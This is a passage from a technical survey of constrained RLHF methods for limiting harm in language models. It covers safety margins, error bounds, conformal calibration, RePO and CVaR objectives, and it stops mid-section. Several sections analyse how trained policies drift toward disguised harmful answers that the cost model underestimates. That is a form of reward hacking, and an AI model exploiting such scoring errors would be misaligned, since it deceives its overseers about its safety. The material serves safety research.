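POSTPI adapts an older kind of guarantee. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh) gives an algorithm that lets the user set a minimum performance and returns a policy that performs below it with probability at most $\delta$. POSTPI uses the initial policy's performance as the minimum and needs only preferences to provide the guarantee.

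For harm, a guarantee of this kind would have two advantages over HC-RLHF's. It would apply to the quantity underlying people's judgements, so low scores from a faulty cost model would not be enough to satisfy it. Like the relative limit that Latham and Moharrami suggest, it also wouldn't depend on where zero falls on the cost scale.

It would also share that limit's weakness, since a harmful starting model sets a low standard. POSTPI would therefore be most useful to a developer who already has an acceptably safe model and wants to make it more helpful but no more harmful. That would require a version with separate preferences for helpfulness and harm, since POSTPI as published protects a single reward. Even then, the guarantee could not cover harms that annotators consistently fail to recognize.

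Tse and colleagues tested POSTPI on simulated control tasks from Safety Gymnasium and found that it reliably provided the guarantee. In a simulator, researchers can compute the true reward and count actual failures, which was not possible for harm in the HC-RLHF experiments. But these tasks are far simpler than open-ended conversation, where the policy can produce a vast range of responses and each comparison covers only two.

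## Safety margins on the cost limit

HC-RLHF's final test can pass a model whose true average harm is over the limit, because the test relies on the cost model's scores. The simplest way to allow for errors in those scores is to tighten the cost limit by a fixed amount, called a safety margin. If the true average cost must stay below zero and the cost model underestimates the average by at most 2 points, keeping the estimated average below −2 is enough. HC-RLHF also trains under a stricter limit, but that limit allows for sampling error instead of errors in the cost model. A margin for cost model error is harder to choose because the error depends on which responses the trained policy gives.

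### The constant in Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues included a margin $d$ in the original constraint, $\mathbb{E}[C] + d \le 0$, and described it as a way to control how often the model gives harmful responses. They set $d$ to 0 in the first round of training and to 3 in the second and third. Under their interpretation of the cost scale, annotators would judge a response with a cost of −3 to be more harmful than a borderline one about 5% of the time.

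The experiments don't vary the margin $d$ on its own. It first appears in the same round as the adversarial prompts and a newly trained cost model, so it is unclear how much the margin contributed to the fall in harmful responses.

In the training algorithm, the margin $d$ affects only the update of the Lagrange multiplier. Suppose the estimated average cost is −1, the multiplier is 1 and its learning rate is 0.04. Without a margin, the policy is 1 point below the limit and the multiplier falls to 0.96. With $d = 3$, the same policy is 2 points above the tightened limit and the multiplier rises to 1.08.

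At a fixed multiplier, adding $d$ to every cost in the policy's objective would not change the policy, because a constant shift cancels out, as does an error in the cost model's zero point. A margin therefore changes the policy only by raising the multiplier. Unlike an ensemble penalty, which can make a response with an uncertain cost more costly relative to the alternatives, a margin leaves the differences between costs unchanged.

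*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (LARA) derives that, for the best policy at each multiplier, the estimated average cost falls at a rate of $V/\beta$ as the multiplier rises. Here $V$ is the variance of the costs among responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. With $V = \beta = 1$, each extra point of margin raises the multiplier by about 1. If the policy's responses to each prompt have nearly equal costs, $V$ is small and the same margin requires a much larger increase in the multiplier.

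### The harmful request under a tighter limit

In the running example, a model can refuse a request for dangerous instructions, give a plain harmful answer, or give a disguised one. The cost model scores these responses −3, 4 and −1 respectively, but the disguised answer's true cost is 4. The table shows the best policy under increasingly strict limits on the estimated average cost, with $\beta = 1$. The goal is a true average cost of at most zero.

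| Limit on estimated average cost | Multiplier | Plain harmful answers | Disguised harmful answers | True average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 | 22% | 72% | 3.6 |
| −1 | 0.56 | 5% | 82% | 3.1 |
| −1.51 | 1 | 0.5% | 73% | 2.1 |
| −2.14 | 1.64 | 0% | 43% | 0 |
| −2.46 | 2 | 0% | 27% | −1.1 |
| −2.9 | 2.97 | 0% | 5% | −2.7 |

Raising the multiplier from 1 to 2 cuts harmful answers from 73% to 27%. A developer could do this by tightening the limit from about −1.5 to −2.5. A margin of 2.14 is just enough to reach the goal.

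The first point of margin makes disguised answers more common, raising their share from 72% to 82%. Differentiating the logarithm of the best policy explains why:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\lambda}\ln\pi_\lambda(y|x) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[\hat c\,|\,x] - \hat c(y)}{\beta}$$

Raising the multiplier makes every response whose estimated cost is below the policy's current average for that prompt more likely. The disguised answer has an estimated cost of −1, so it gains probability until the average falls to −1, and then loses it. Up to that point, the margin mostly removes plain harmful answers, which the cost model already scores correctly. A small margin can therefore make an underestimated harm more frequent.

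The margin can also be too large. In the example, no policy can have an estimated average cost below −3, the cost of a refusal, so the multiplier would rise forever if the margin pushed the limit below −3. If the cost model also scored the disguised answer at −3, no margin would help, because at least 95% of answers would be harmful at any multiplier.

The LARA paper measured the multiplier's effect using best-of-n sampling with two three-billion-parameter models on prompts from BeaverTails. As the theory predicts, multipliers below the calibrated value broke the cost limit, while larger ones met it but reduced helpfulness. For the Llama model, the calibrated value was 0.6. A separate cost model from the Safe RLHF project rated responses as highly harmful at a multiplier of zero, and its scores showed little further improvement in harmlessness when the multiplier rose from 0.6 to 2.

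GPT-4o mini, a general-purpose language model used as a second judge, rated harmlessness about the same at all three multipliers. The paper attributes this to the judge, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings were strongly correlated (0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Safe RLHF models). But the higher multipliers may also have selected responses that cost models score well but that aren't much safer, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

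### A margin with a guarantee

Latham and Moharrami calculate a margin that is large enough with high probability. Their paper concerns a minimum reward for a protected group, but reversing the signs turns this into a limit $\tau$ on average cost. The key quantity is a uniform error bound $\varepsilon$, which satisfies

$$|\hat c(x,y) - c(x,y)| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every prompt } x \text{ and response } y$$

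with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the collection of preference data.

If no response's cost is underestimated by more than $\varepsilon$, no policy's average cost is either. A policy trained without a margin can therefore exceed the limit by at most $\varepsilon$, plus an optimization error that shrinks as training continues. If training instead holds the estimated average to $\tau - \varepsilon$, then

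$$\mathbb{E}[c] \le \mathbb{E}[\hat c] + \varepsilon \le \tau$$

This argument applies to any policy that training produces, including one that has shifted towards the responses whose costs are most underestimated. An error rate measured on an existing test set doesn't protect against that shift.

Their conservative algorithm works as follows:

1. Fit the reward and cost scores to the comparisons, and tighten the limit by $\varepsilon$.
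2. If the best policy with a multiplier of zero already meets the tighter limit, return it.
3. Otherwise, check the policy that always gives the response with the lowest estimated cost. If even this policy has no room below the tighter limit, stop without returning a policy.
4. Search for the multiplier by repeatedly halving an interval, one end of which always meets the tighter limit. Return the policy at that end.

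Like HC-RLHF, the algorithm can end without returning a model. But it checks the constraint by calculating the average estimated cost exactly, instead of scoring a sample of test responses.

#### What the margin costs in helpfulness

Let $J$ be the average true reward minus the KL penalty, $\pi^*$ the best policy that truly meets the limit, and $\hat\pi$ the policy that the algorithm returns. Apart from a search error that halves at every step, the loss is at most

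$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \min\Big\{2\varepsilon_r,\; \frac{\varepsilon_r^2}{2\beta}\Big\} + 2R\,\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon_r$ is a uniform error bound for the reward model and $R$ is an upper bound on the multiplier. The first term comes from errors in the reward. The second comes from the constraint, and contains $2\varepsilon$ because the error can count twice. The cost model may overestimate the best policy's average cost by $\varepsilon$, and the margin tightens the limit by another $\varepsilon$. The multiplier converts this difference from cost into reward.

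The bound on the multiplier also depends on the margin. It equals

$$R = \frac{\Delta}{\rho - \varepsilon}$$

where $\rho$ is how far below the original limit some safe policy's estimated cost lies, and $\Delta$ is how much better the best unconstrained policy scores on the estimated objective.

Suppose the safe policy always refuses, with $\rho = 3$ and $\Delta = 6$. With a margin of 0.5, $R$ and the constraint term are both 2.4. With a margin of 1, $R$ is 3 and the constraint term is 6, as large as the gap between the unconstrained policy and refusing everything. In general, the constraint term is at least as large as this gap once the margin reaches a third of $\rho$. Using the multiplier the algorithm finds instead of $R$ can give a smaller bound.

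A uniform margin can also be far larger than necessary. In the running example, the cost model underestimates the disguised answer by 5 points, so $\varepsilon$ must be at least 5. The tighter limit would be −5, which no policy can meet, so the algorithm would return nothing. Yet a margin of 2.14 is enough, because the cost model's average underestimate is only 2.14 for a policy that gives the disguised answer 43% of the time.

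### What the guarantee assumes

Latham and Moharrami's guarantee requires the strong assumption that the true reward and true cost are both weighted sums of a known, fixed set of features. The features can come from a frozen neural network, but fitting a weighted sum to them doesn't prove that the true cost has this form. Their error bound doesn't automatically apply to a cost model whose whole network is trained on the comparisons, as in Safe RLHF.

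The reference policy must give every response in a finite set nonzero probability, and the comparisons must be varied enough to determine the weight of every feature. Even then, the error bound can be large, because a type of response can be so rare that the data barely constrain its score.

The algorithm also needs exact averages over the prompts and the policy's responses. A developer can compute these when each prompt has a short list of candidate answers, but a language model that writes freely has too many possible responses to average exactly. Sampling them would introduce an error that the proof doesn't cover. Finally, some policy's true cost must be below the limit, and a gap of more than $2\varepsilon$ is enough to ensure that the conservative problem has a solution.

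Another assumption is that the comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model with the true costs, so $\varepsilon$ covers the error from having a finite number of comparisons, but not errors that annotators make consistently.

### Why the calculated margin can be useless

The size of $\varepsilon$ depends on how much each comparison reveals about the costs. Leaving out a regularization term, the formula is

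$$\varepsilon = \min\Big\{2B,\;\; K\sqrt{\frac{p + \ln(3/\delta)}{\gamma^2 N}}\;\max_{x,y} u(x,y)\Big\}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{2 + e^{2B} + e^{-2B}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of comparisons, $p$ is the number of features, and $K$ is an unspecified constant. The weight vector has length at most $B$ and each response's feature vector has length at most 1, so all costs lie between $-B$ and $B$. The function $u$ measures how unfamiliar a response's features are, much like the last-layer uncertainty estimates for reward models.

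The problem is the curvature constant $\gamma$, which describes the least informative comparison possible, where the two costs differ by $2B$. If that difference is 200 points, annotators will choose the more harmful response almost every time, but they would also do so if it were 150, so their choice reveals almost nothing about the size of the difference. The formula covers the case where every comparison is like this.

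$\gamma$ is about 0.1 when $B = 1$ and about 0.00005 when $B = 5$. In Latham and Moharrami's experiment on PKU-SafeRLHF, the longest fitted weight vector had a length of about 116. Using that value for $B$ gives a $\gamma$ of about $2 \times 10^{-101}$, and a useful bound would take more than $10^{200}$ comparisons. The minimum in the formula is then $2B = 232$. Any two scores between −116 and 116 differ by at most 232, so this bound holds without any data. By comparison, the policy in the experiment had to improve its average constrained score by about 0.24.

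The paper's appendix derives a sharper bound that, given enough data, depends mainly on $1/\sqrt{\gamma}$ instead of $1/\gamma$. For this experiment, the bound would still require more than $10^{100}$ comparisons to be useful.

Shorter weight vectors wouldn't entirely solve the problem. The experiment used 768 features, which makes the largest value of $u$ at least about 20. With $K = 1$, $B = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, a developer would need about 27 million comparisons to bring $\varepsilon$ down to 1, and the experiment's dataset had about 74,000. Latham and Moharrami also give a bound on the average error of a particular policy. This bound can be much smaller because it doesn't depend on the single most unfamiliar response, but it contains the same curvature constant.

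#### What the experiment tested

The experiment maximizes safety and constrains helpfulness, so it doesn't test a margin on harm. The policy only chooses between the two responses that the dataset supplies for each prompt, and it must close 70% of the estimated helpfulness gap between the reference policy and always choosing the more helpful response. The researchers used their basic algorithm with an improvised step size and no margin, and didn't run the conservative one.

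The policy's shortfall on helpfulness fell from 0.2394 to 0.0006 on the training data and to zero on the test data, while its average safety score rose from −1.90 to −1.60. These figures come from the same learned scores that the algorithm optimized, and Latham and Moharrami note that the figures don't measure true welfare.

A second set of simulations did use known true rewards, with 100 prompts, ten responses per prompt and up to 3,000 comparisons. The true violation approached zero as the number of comparisons grew. This supports the theory where its assumptions hold, but these simulations didn't add a margin either.

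### SACPO's bound on violations

An earlier theorem, in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024), leads to a much larger bound from similar assumptions. The paper introduces SACPO, a method that trains the model on helpfulness data and then retrains the result on safety data. For the idealized policy, this gives the same answer as training for both goals together because $e^{(r-\lambda c)/\beta}$ is the product of a reward factor and a cost factor. Each stage learns directly from labelled responses, without a separate reward or cost model.

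The theorem assumes that the trained policy meets the limit according to the estimated cost. Let $u_r(y)$ and $u_c(y)$ be bounds on the errors in the reward and cost of a response, $\lambda^*$ the ideal multiplier and $\hat\lambda$ the one used. The true average cost then exceeds the limit by at most

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\Big[u_c(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{2}{\beta}\big(u_r(y) + \lambda^* u_c(y) + |\lambda^* - \hat\lambda|\,B\big)\Big)\Big]$$

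If both errors are at most 0.5 for every response and both multipliers are 1, the bound is about 3.7 with $\beta = 1$ and about 240 million with $\beta = 0.1$, the value in most of SACPO's experiments. Latham and Moharrami's argument gives a bound of 0.5 in both cases.

The exponential appears because SACPO's bound averages the errors over the responses of the ideal policy $\pi^*$, which the developer doesn't have. The proof must allow for how many times more often the trained policy might give a response than $\pi^*$ does, and this ratio can grow exponentially with the errors divided by $\beta$. Latham and Moharrami avoid comparing the two policies by scoring the trained policy's own responses with both the true and the estimated costs.

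The exponential still describes a real danger, because a weaker KL penalty moves the policy further towards responses whose costs the model underestimates. A uniform bound remains valid after this shift only because it uses the largest error for every response.

SACPO's practical version, P-SACPO, applies the margin to the multiplier instead of the cost limit. Wachi and colleagues considered repeated updates of the multiplier too slow and unstable, because each one requires a noisy evaluation of the language model. P-SACPO sets the multiplier to a deliberately high value, 10 in the experiments, and trains one cautious model. It then averages that model's weights with those of the model trained for helpfulness, in proportions of 25%, 50% or 75%, to recover some helpfulness.

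In GPT-4's evaluation, this balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than averaging two models, one trained for each goal. The experiment compares win rates and doesn't test whether any model met a stated cost limit, so it provides no evidence about the theorem.

LARA's paper suggests another way to be cautious about the multiplier, as a heuristic without a proof. A developer could resample the calibration prompts many times, calculate the multiplier for each sample, and use one of the highest values. This allows for uncertainty about which prompts were sampled, but not for errors in the cost model, because every calculation uses the same one.

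### Cutoffs calibrated on human labels

A developer can measure the cost model's error against human labels instead of deriving a theoretical bound on it. Conformal methods use labelled examples to choose a threshold that keeps the error rate at a chosen level on new examples from the same source. They work with any form of underlying model.

*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) calibrates a cutoff on an automatic harm score. For each of $n$ prompts, the language model generates a set of candidate responses, and both people and the automatic scorer rate how harmful each one is. For any cutoff $t$, the developer keeps only the candidates with an automatic score below $t$ and records the worst human rating among them. If no candidate remains, the model declines to answer, which counts as zero harm.

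Raising the cutoff can only add candidates, so the worst rating never improves. The method calculates an upper confidence bound on the overall risk at each cutoff, starting with the strictest, and chooses the last cutoff before the bound exceeds the target. The risk can be the average rating or a measure that gives more weight to the worst cases.

For example, suppose people label each response to 500 prompts as harmful or harmless, and the developer wants a harmful response to survive on at most 10% of prompts, with 95% confidence. Using the normal approximation, the method can accept a cutoff at which a harmful response survives on 40 of the 500 prompts, or 8%, because the upper confidence bound is then just under 10%. If the cost model underestimates many harms, more harmful responses will survive at each cutoff, and calibration will result in a stricter cutoff.

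In the running example, the cost model scores the disguised answer at −1 and the refusal at −3, so a cutoff between them removes the disguised answer. If it scored both at −3, no cutoff could separate them, and calibration on such prompts would make the language model decline every request. A margin chosen in advance would instead leave at least 95% of the answers harmful. The calibrated method fails more safely because it uses ratings that don't come from the cost model.

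Because the calibration uses the worst human rating among the surviving candidates, the guarantee holds however the developer chooses among them, even if they always pick the one with the highest reward. This addresses the safety hacking described earlier, where picking the highest-reward response from a larger set made it easier for an unsafe response to pass the filter. But the guarantee holds only if the developer generates candidate sets the same way as during calibration, since a larger set is more likely to include a harmful response that survives the cutoff.

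The paper's introduction describes the guarantee as valid for finite samples, but the theorem for the main method holds only as the number of calibration prompts grows without limit. Chen and colleagues also test two versions that are more conservative and have bounds that are valid for any number of prompts.

In the experiment, Llama 2 7B responded to 10,000 prompts chosen to elicit toxic text. Detoxify, an automatic toxicity classifier, stood in for human raters, and versions of it retrained on skewed data served as the inaccurate scorers. When the limit applied to the average toxicity of the worst responses, the measured risk stayed within the limit on held-out prompts. The method needed fewer samples to find an acceptable response when the scorer agreed more closely with the simulated raters. The experiment shows that the calibration works when one classifier disagrees with another, but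 real raters may disagree with a classifier in other ways.

#### Deferring to a more cautious judge

*Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) calibrates when a helpful model should defer to a more cautious one, called the Guardian. The helpful model scores a list of possible answers. If the top score exceeds every other score by more than a threshold, the system gives that answer. Otherwise, the Guardian chooses among the answers within the threshold of the top score. A higher threshold therefore sends more decisions to the Guardian.

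For each calibration example, the loss is the difference between the Guardian's score for its favourite answer on the full list and its score for the best answer within the threshold. With losses between 0 and 1, the method chooses the lowest threshold at which the average loss $\hat L$ satisfies

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat L + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The expected loss on a new example is then at most $\alpha$ for any number of calibration examples. This guarantee requires the new and calibration examples to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution, as when all are drawn independently from the same source.

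With 500 examples and $\alpha = 0.1$, the method allows 49 failures, compared with 40 in the previous example. It allows more because its guarantee covers the average over calibration sets. Some sets will produce a threshold with an expected loss above 10%, offset by others below it. Chen and colleagues' method instead limits how often calibration produces a threshold whose expected loss exceeds the target.

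Overman and Bayati tested their method on 3,552 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF where the more helpful of two responses was also less safe. GPT-4.1 scored the responses for helpfulness, and the Guardian chose the one with the lower human severity label. Over 30 random splits, each with 500 examples for calibration and 500 for testing, the average excess severity stayed within every budget from 0.1 to 0.6. The method also chose the more helpful response more often than random deferral at the same level of harm.

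This Guardian could read human labels for the responses it was choosing between, which a deployed Guardian could not do. A deployed Guardian would be another model or a person, and the guarantee would apply to harm as that Guardian scores it. If it missed the same harms as the helpful model, the measured loss would stay low despite those harms. Overman and Bayati limit their method to choices from a list and say that free-form text would need specially designed losses.

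### Using human labels to set a training margin

Both conformal methods leave the language models' weights unchanged, and their guarantees depend on this. Chen and colleagues also state that their guarantee holds only for prompts from the same distribution as the calibration prompts. When a margin is used in training, there is also the problem that the policy changes in response to it, which changes the average underestimate that the margin is supposed to cover.

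In the running example, a developer might ask people to label the reference policy's responses before training. The reference policy has an estimated average cost of 0 and a true average cost of 1.7, so the developer might choose a margin of 1.7. Training with that margin raises the multiplier to about 1.2, but the trained policy still gives harmful answers 66% of the time and has a true average cost of 1.6. The margin is too small because training has moved the policy towards the disguised answer.

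If the developer instead labels responses from a policy already trained with a limit of zero, the average underestimate is 3.6. A margin that large would require an estimated average of −3.6, which no policy can reach. The right margin, 2.14, equals the average underestimate for the policy trained with that margin, so the developer can't find it by measuring either of the earlier policies. They could raise the margin in steps, collecting new labels after each round of training, and then test the final model on fresh labelled responses.

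## Constraints on rare and severe harms

Even a perfectly chosen margin controls only the average cost, which can be low even when a few responses are very harmful. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this problem safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model's answers to two prompts cost −10 and 5, so the average of −2.5 meets a limit of zero even though the second answer is harmful.

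Lower scores for refusals make the limit more permissive. If refusals score −10 and harmful answers score 5, a limit of zero on the average score allows up to two thirds of answers to be harmful. If refusals score −20, it allows up to 80%.

The offsetting would be limited if costs could not be negative, a case that Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) analyse in *Beyond Average Safety*. An average cost of at most 0.5 would then mean that at most 5% of costs could exceed 10, and they construct distributions that come arbitrarily close to that share. The scores in Safe RLHF can be negative, so its limit on the average does not cap the share of severe harms in this way.

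### Four stricter limits

According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), limits on expected cost are the most common kind in safe reinforcement learning, and limits that must hold at every step are the strictest. Several other kinds fall between these two in strictness. To define them for language models, let $C$ be the cost of a response to a randomly drawn prompt, and let $Q(q)$ be its quantile function. For example, $Q(0.9)$ is the cost that 90% of responses do not exceed.

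A per-prompt constraint applies the limit to each prompt separately:

$$\mathbb{E}[C \mid x] \le \tau \quad \text{for every prompt } x$$

Limiting the average cost for each prompt prevents safe answers to cooking questions from offsetting harmful answers about weapons, but safe and harmful answers to the same prompt can still offset each other. Peng and colleagues use a stricter constraint that requires every response to every prompt to have a cost of at most $\tau$.

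A chance constraint caps the share of responses above a threshold:

$$\Pr(C > \tau) \le \alpha$$

The constraint does not depend on how far a cost exceeds the threshold $\tau$. With $\tau = 5$, a cost of 6 counts the same as a cost of 60.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of responses. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for control tasks, gives the definition and the matching constraint:

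$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(C) = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\int_{1-\varepsilon}^{1} Q(q)\,dq \;\le\; \tau$$

CVaR, the average cost of the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of responses, equals the ordinary average when $\varepsilon = 1$ and approaches the highest cost as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. A policy that meets a CVaR limit also meets a chance constraint with the same threshold and $\alpha = \varepsilon$. For example, if the worst tenth of responses have an average cost of at most $\tau$, no more than a tenth of responses can have a cost above $\tau$.

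First-order stochastic dominance compares the policy with the reference policy at every quantile:

$$Q_\pi(q) \le Q_{\text{ref}}(q) \quad \text{for every } q \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

A policy that meets this condition exceeds any harm-cost threshold no more often than the reference policy does, and its average harm cost and CVaR are no higher. Like other relative limits, this condition is easy to meet when the reference policy is harmful.

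Which of two policies is safer can depend on which of these measures is used. Suppose policy A's responses have a harm cost of −5 in 95% of cases and 20 in 5%, while policy B's have a harm cost of −3 in 80% of cases and 1 in 20%.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | −3.75 | −2.2 |
| Share of responses above 0 | 5% | 20% |
| Share of responses above 10 | 5% | 0% |
| Average of the worst tenth | 7.5 | 1 |

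Policy A has a lower harm cost than policy B at most quantiles but a higher one at the top, so neither policy dominates the other. A developer who limits the average cost, or the share of responses with a cost above zero, will prefer A, while one who limits the share above 10, or the average of the worst tenth, will prefer B.

### Penalizing each violation

Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), the method of Peng and colleagues, replaces each cost with its positive part, $C^+ = \max(C, 0)$. A response that costs −10 then counts as zero and has nothing left over to offset another. The average of $C^+$ is zero exactly when no response costs more than zero, so one average can express a limit on every response. Training maximizes

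$$\mathbb{E}\big[R - \lambda\,C^+\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

and raises $\lambda$ in proportion to the average of $C^+$. For the two answers that cost −10 and 5, Safe RLHF's multiplier falls because the average is −2.5. RePO's penalty weight rises because the average positive part is 2.5. The weight never falls, so Peng and colleagues cap it.

In practice, RePO splits each batch by the sign of the cost. It trains the model for helpfulness alone on responses whose cost is zero or less, and for helpfulness minus the weighted cost on the rest. A language model gives almost every possible response some probability, so training can make violations rare but can't rule them out.

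Peng and colleagues first compared the methods when the average cost already satisfies the constraint. They chose training prompts on which Alpaca-7B had an average cost below zero, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Safe RLHF made no further progress on safety. In the last steps of training, about a third of each batch of 128 responses was still unsafe under Safe RLHF, compared with a few under RePO.

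They then compared RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO on test prompts. The cost model used in training scored the responses to PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, and GPT-4o judged the safety of responses to a mostly different set of prompts.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe by the cost model | Safe by GPT-4o | Change in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% | – |
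| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% | −0.19 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% | +2.90 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

The Alpaca rows show safety compensation. Safe RLHF's average cost was 12.5 points below the limit, yet 9.4% of its responses exceeded it. RePO's average cost was only slightly lower, but it cut that share to 3.9%.

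The comparison with Safe RLHF does not test the positive part alone, although Peng and colleagues treat it as if it does. For Alpaca, they used the Safe RLHF project's released Beaver model rather than training a new one with matched settings. For Llama, RePO's learning rate was 2.5 times Safe RLHF's. GPT-4o's judgments make it unlikely that RePO merely exploited the cost model, but they don't show what caused the improvement.

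Discarding negative costs also has a drawback when the cost model underestimates a harm. In the running example, the refusal scores −3 and the disguised answer scores −1. RePO treats both costs as zero, so only the rewards separate the two responses. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy then gives harmful answers at least 95% of the time at any penalty weight, compared with 73% under the original costs and a multiplier of 1.

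A safety margin would help RePO more directly than it helps Safe RLHF. If the penalty started at a cost of −2 instead of zero, the disguised answer would have a penalized cost of 1 and the refusal would still have none. A weight of 6 would then reduce harmful answers to about 5%.

Constraints can also apply to each response as it is generated. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, give each response a safety budget and subtract a cost for each token. Costs can't be negative, so later safe text can't restore the budget. A response that uses up its budget gets a very large penalty. They prove that the ideal policy stays within budget with probability one. Their practical search procedure reached safety rates of 91.04% with Alpaca-7B and 100% with Beaver-v3. The theorem takes the safety cost as given, so it doesn't cover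 harms that the cost misses.

### Capping the share of failures

Entesari and Fazlyab apply a chance constraint to a different problem, which is how to fine-tune a model on new data without losing its existing safety training. They don't use a cost model. Their safety dataset contains 5,000 prompts, each paired with a safe answer, and they measure how much less likely each answer becomes during fine-tuning:

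$$\Delta_i = \log \pi_{\text{start}}(y_i|x_i) - \log \pi(y_i|x_i)$$

The constraint allows $\Delta_i$ to exceed a threshold $\tau$ on at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the examples. Counting violations gives training no gradient to follow, because a small change in the model usually leaves the count unchanged. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore replace the count with a smoother quantity that is never smaller:

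$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \max\big(1 + b(\Delta_i - \tau),\,0\big) \le \alpha$$

When a fine-tuning step would break this limit, the algorithm makes the smallest change to the step that avoids it.

The main experiments use $\tau = 0.1$, $b = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.05$. The expression inside the maximum simplifies to $10\Delta_i$, so the constraint requires the average positive part of $\Delta_i$ to be at most 0.005. This is much stricter than letting 5% of examples exceed 0.1. It also depends on the size of each $\Delta_i$, so one example with $\Delta_i = 1$ counts as much as ten with $\Delta_i = 0.1$. In practice, the method works more like RePO's penalty than like a cap on the number of failures.

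The experiments fine-tuned three models on ordinary tasks mixed with an equal number of harmful examples. A classifier then checked the models' answers to 700 harmful prompts. For Qwen-3.5-4B, whose task was to label film reviews by sentiment, the classifier flagged 35.0% of answers before fine-tuning, 54.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 34.0% after constrained fine-tuning. Task accuracy was 97.3% with ordinary fine-tuning and 95.7% with the constraint.

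The method preserves the starting model's level of safety, even if that level is low. The classifier flagged 78.6% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers before fine-tuning on the same task and 77.6% afterwards. For Qwen-3.5-9B, the share of flagged answers stayed at about 54%, but the worst answers got somewhat worse, with the 90th percentile of the classifier's harm probability rising from 0.78 to 0.84.

Because the safety answers are fixed, training can't exploit a scoring error to make them look safe. But a model can remain likely to give every one of these answers and still respond harmfully to a prompt outside the dataset. Entesari and Fazlyab leave for future work a version that scores the model's own responses.

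### Training on the worst responses

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha et al., 2025) uses CVaR as the training objective instead of as a constraint. In each round, the model generates a batch of responses and a reward model scores them. The first rounds train on the whole batch so that the model has enough good responses to learn from, and later rounds gradually discard the highest-scoring ones. With a risk level of 0.4 and a batch of 100, training would end up using only the worst 40.

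The tests covered sentiment and toxicity, using one reward and no separate harm limit. GPT-2 had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. On the most negative prompts, the average sentiment score was −2.61 before training, −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 after the risk-averse version. Perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to good sample text, was slightly higher with the risk-averse version (47.4) than with ordinary RLHF (44.3). A six-billion-parameter model, GPT-J, showed the same pattern in a single run. These are small, old models, and continuing a rude comment politely is much easier than recognizing a disguised request for dangerous instructions.

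Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train one model that users can set to different risk levels. They use an equivalent formula for CVaR, which for costs is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(C) = \min_\eta\Big\{\eta + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\eta)^+\big]\Big\}$$

The best $\eta$ is the cost at which the worst fraction begins. A small network learns to predict it for each prompt and risk level. The formula also connects CVaR to RePO. Setting $\eta = 0$ gives $\mathbb{E}[C^+]/\varepsilon$, so CVaR can't exceed that value. For example, if the average positive part is 0.01, the worst tenth of responses have an average cost of at most 0.1.

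Liu and colleagues calculate CVaR separately for each prompt and average the results. This targets the worst responses to every prompt, whereas the worst fraction of the whole batch may come mostly from a few difficult prompts. But averaging brings back safety compensation. If the worst tenth of responses have a mean cost of −10 on one prompt and 5 on another, the average is −2.5, so the first prompt offsets the harm on the second.

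On Safe RLHF prompts, a 70-million-parameter model trained on the worst 10% of responses had an average cost of about −8.5 over the worst fifth of its responses, compared with −5.6 for one trained on the worst 90%. The adjustable model nearly matched models trained separately for each risk level. Liu and colleagues confirmed this match using an independent language model as a judge, but they didn't use it to compare risk-averse models with one trained on average reward. The evidence that risk-averse training reduces the worst harms therefore comes only from the learned cost.

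### RAD and the whole distribution of costs

Chittepu and colleagues set out to constrain the whole distribution of costs with RAD (Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance). RAD compares the quantiles of the policy's costs with those of the reference policy. Two quantities describe the difference:

$$G_w = \int_0^1 w(q)\,\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_\pi(q)\big)^+ dq, \qquad L_w = \int_0^1 w(q)\,\big(Q_\pi(q) - Q_{\text{ref}}(q)\big)^+ dq$$

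The gain $G_w$ sums over the quantiles at which the new policy has a lower cost, and the loss $L_w$ sums over those at which it has a higher cost. The weights $w(q)$ set how much each quantile matters. RAD maximizes reward, with the usual KL penalty, subject to $G_w \ge \kappa$.

The difference between gain and loss is the reduction in a weighted average of costs:

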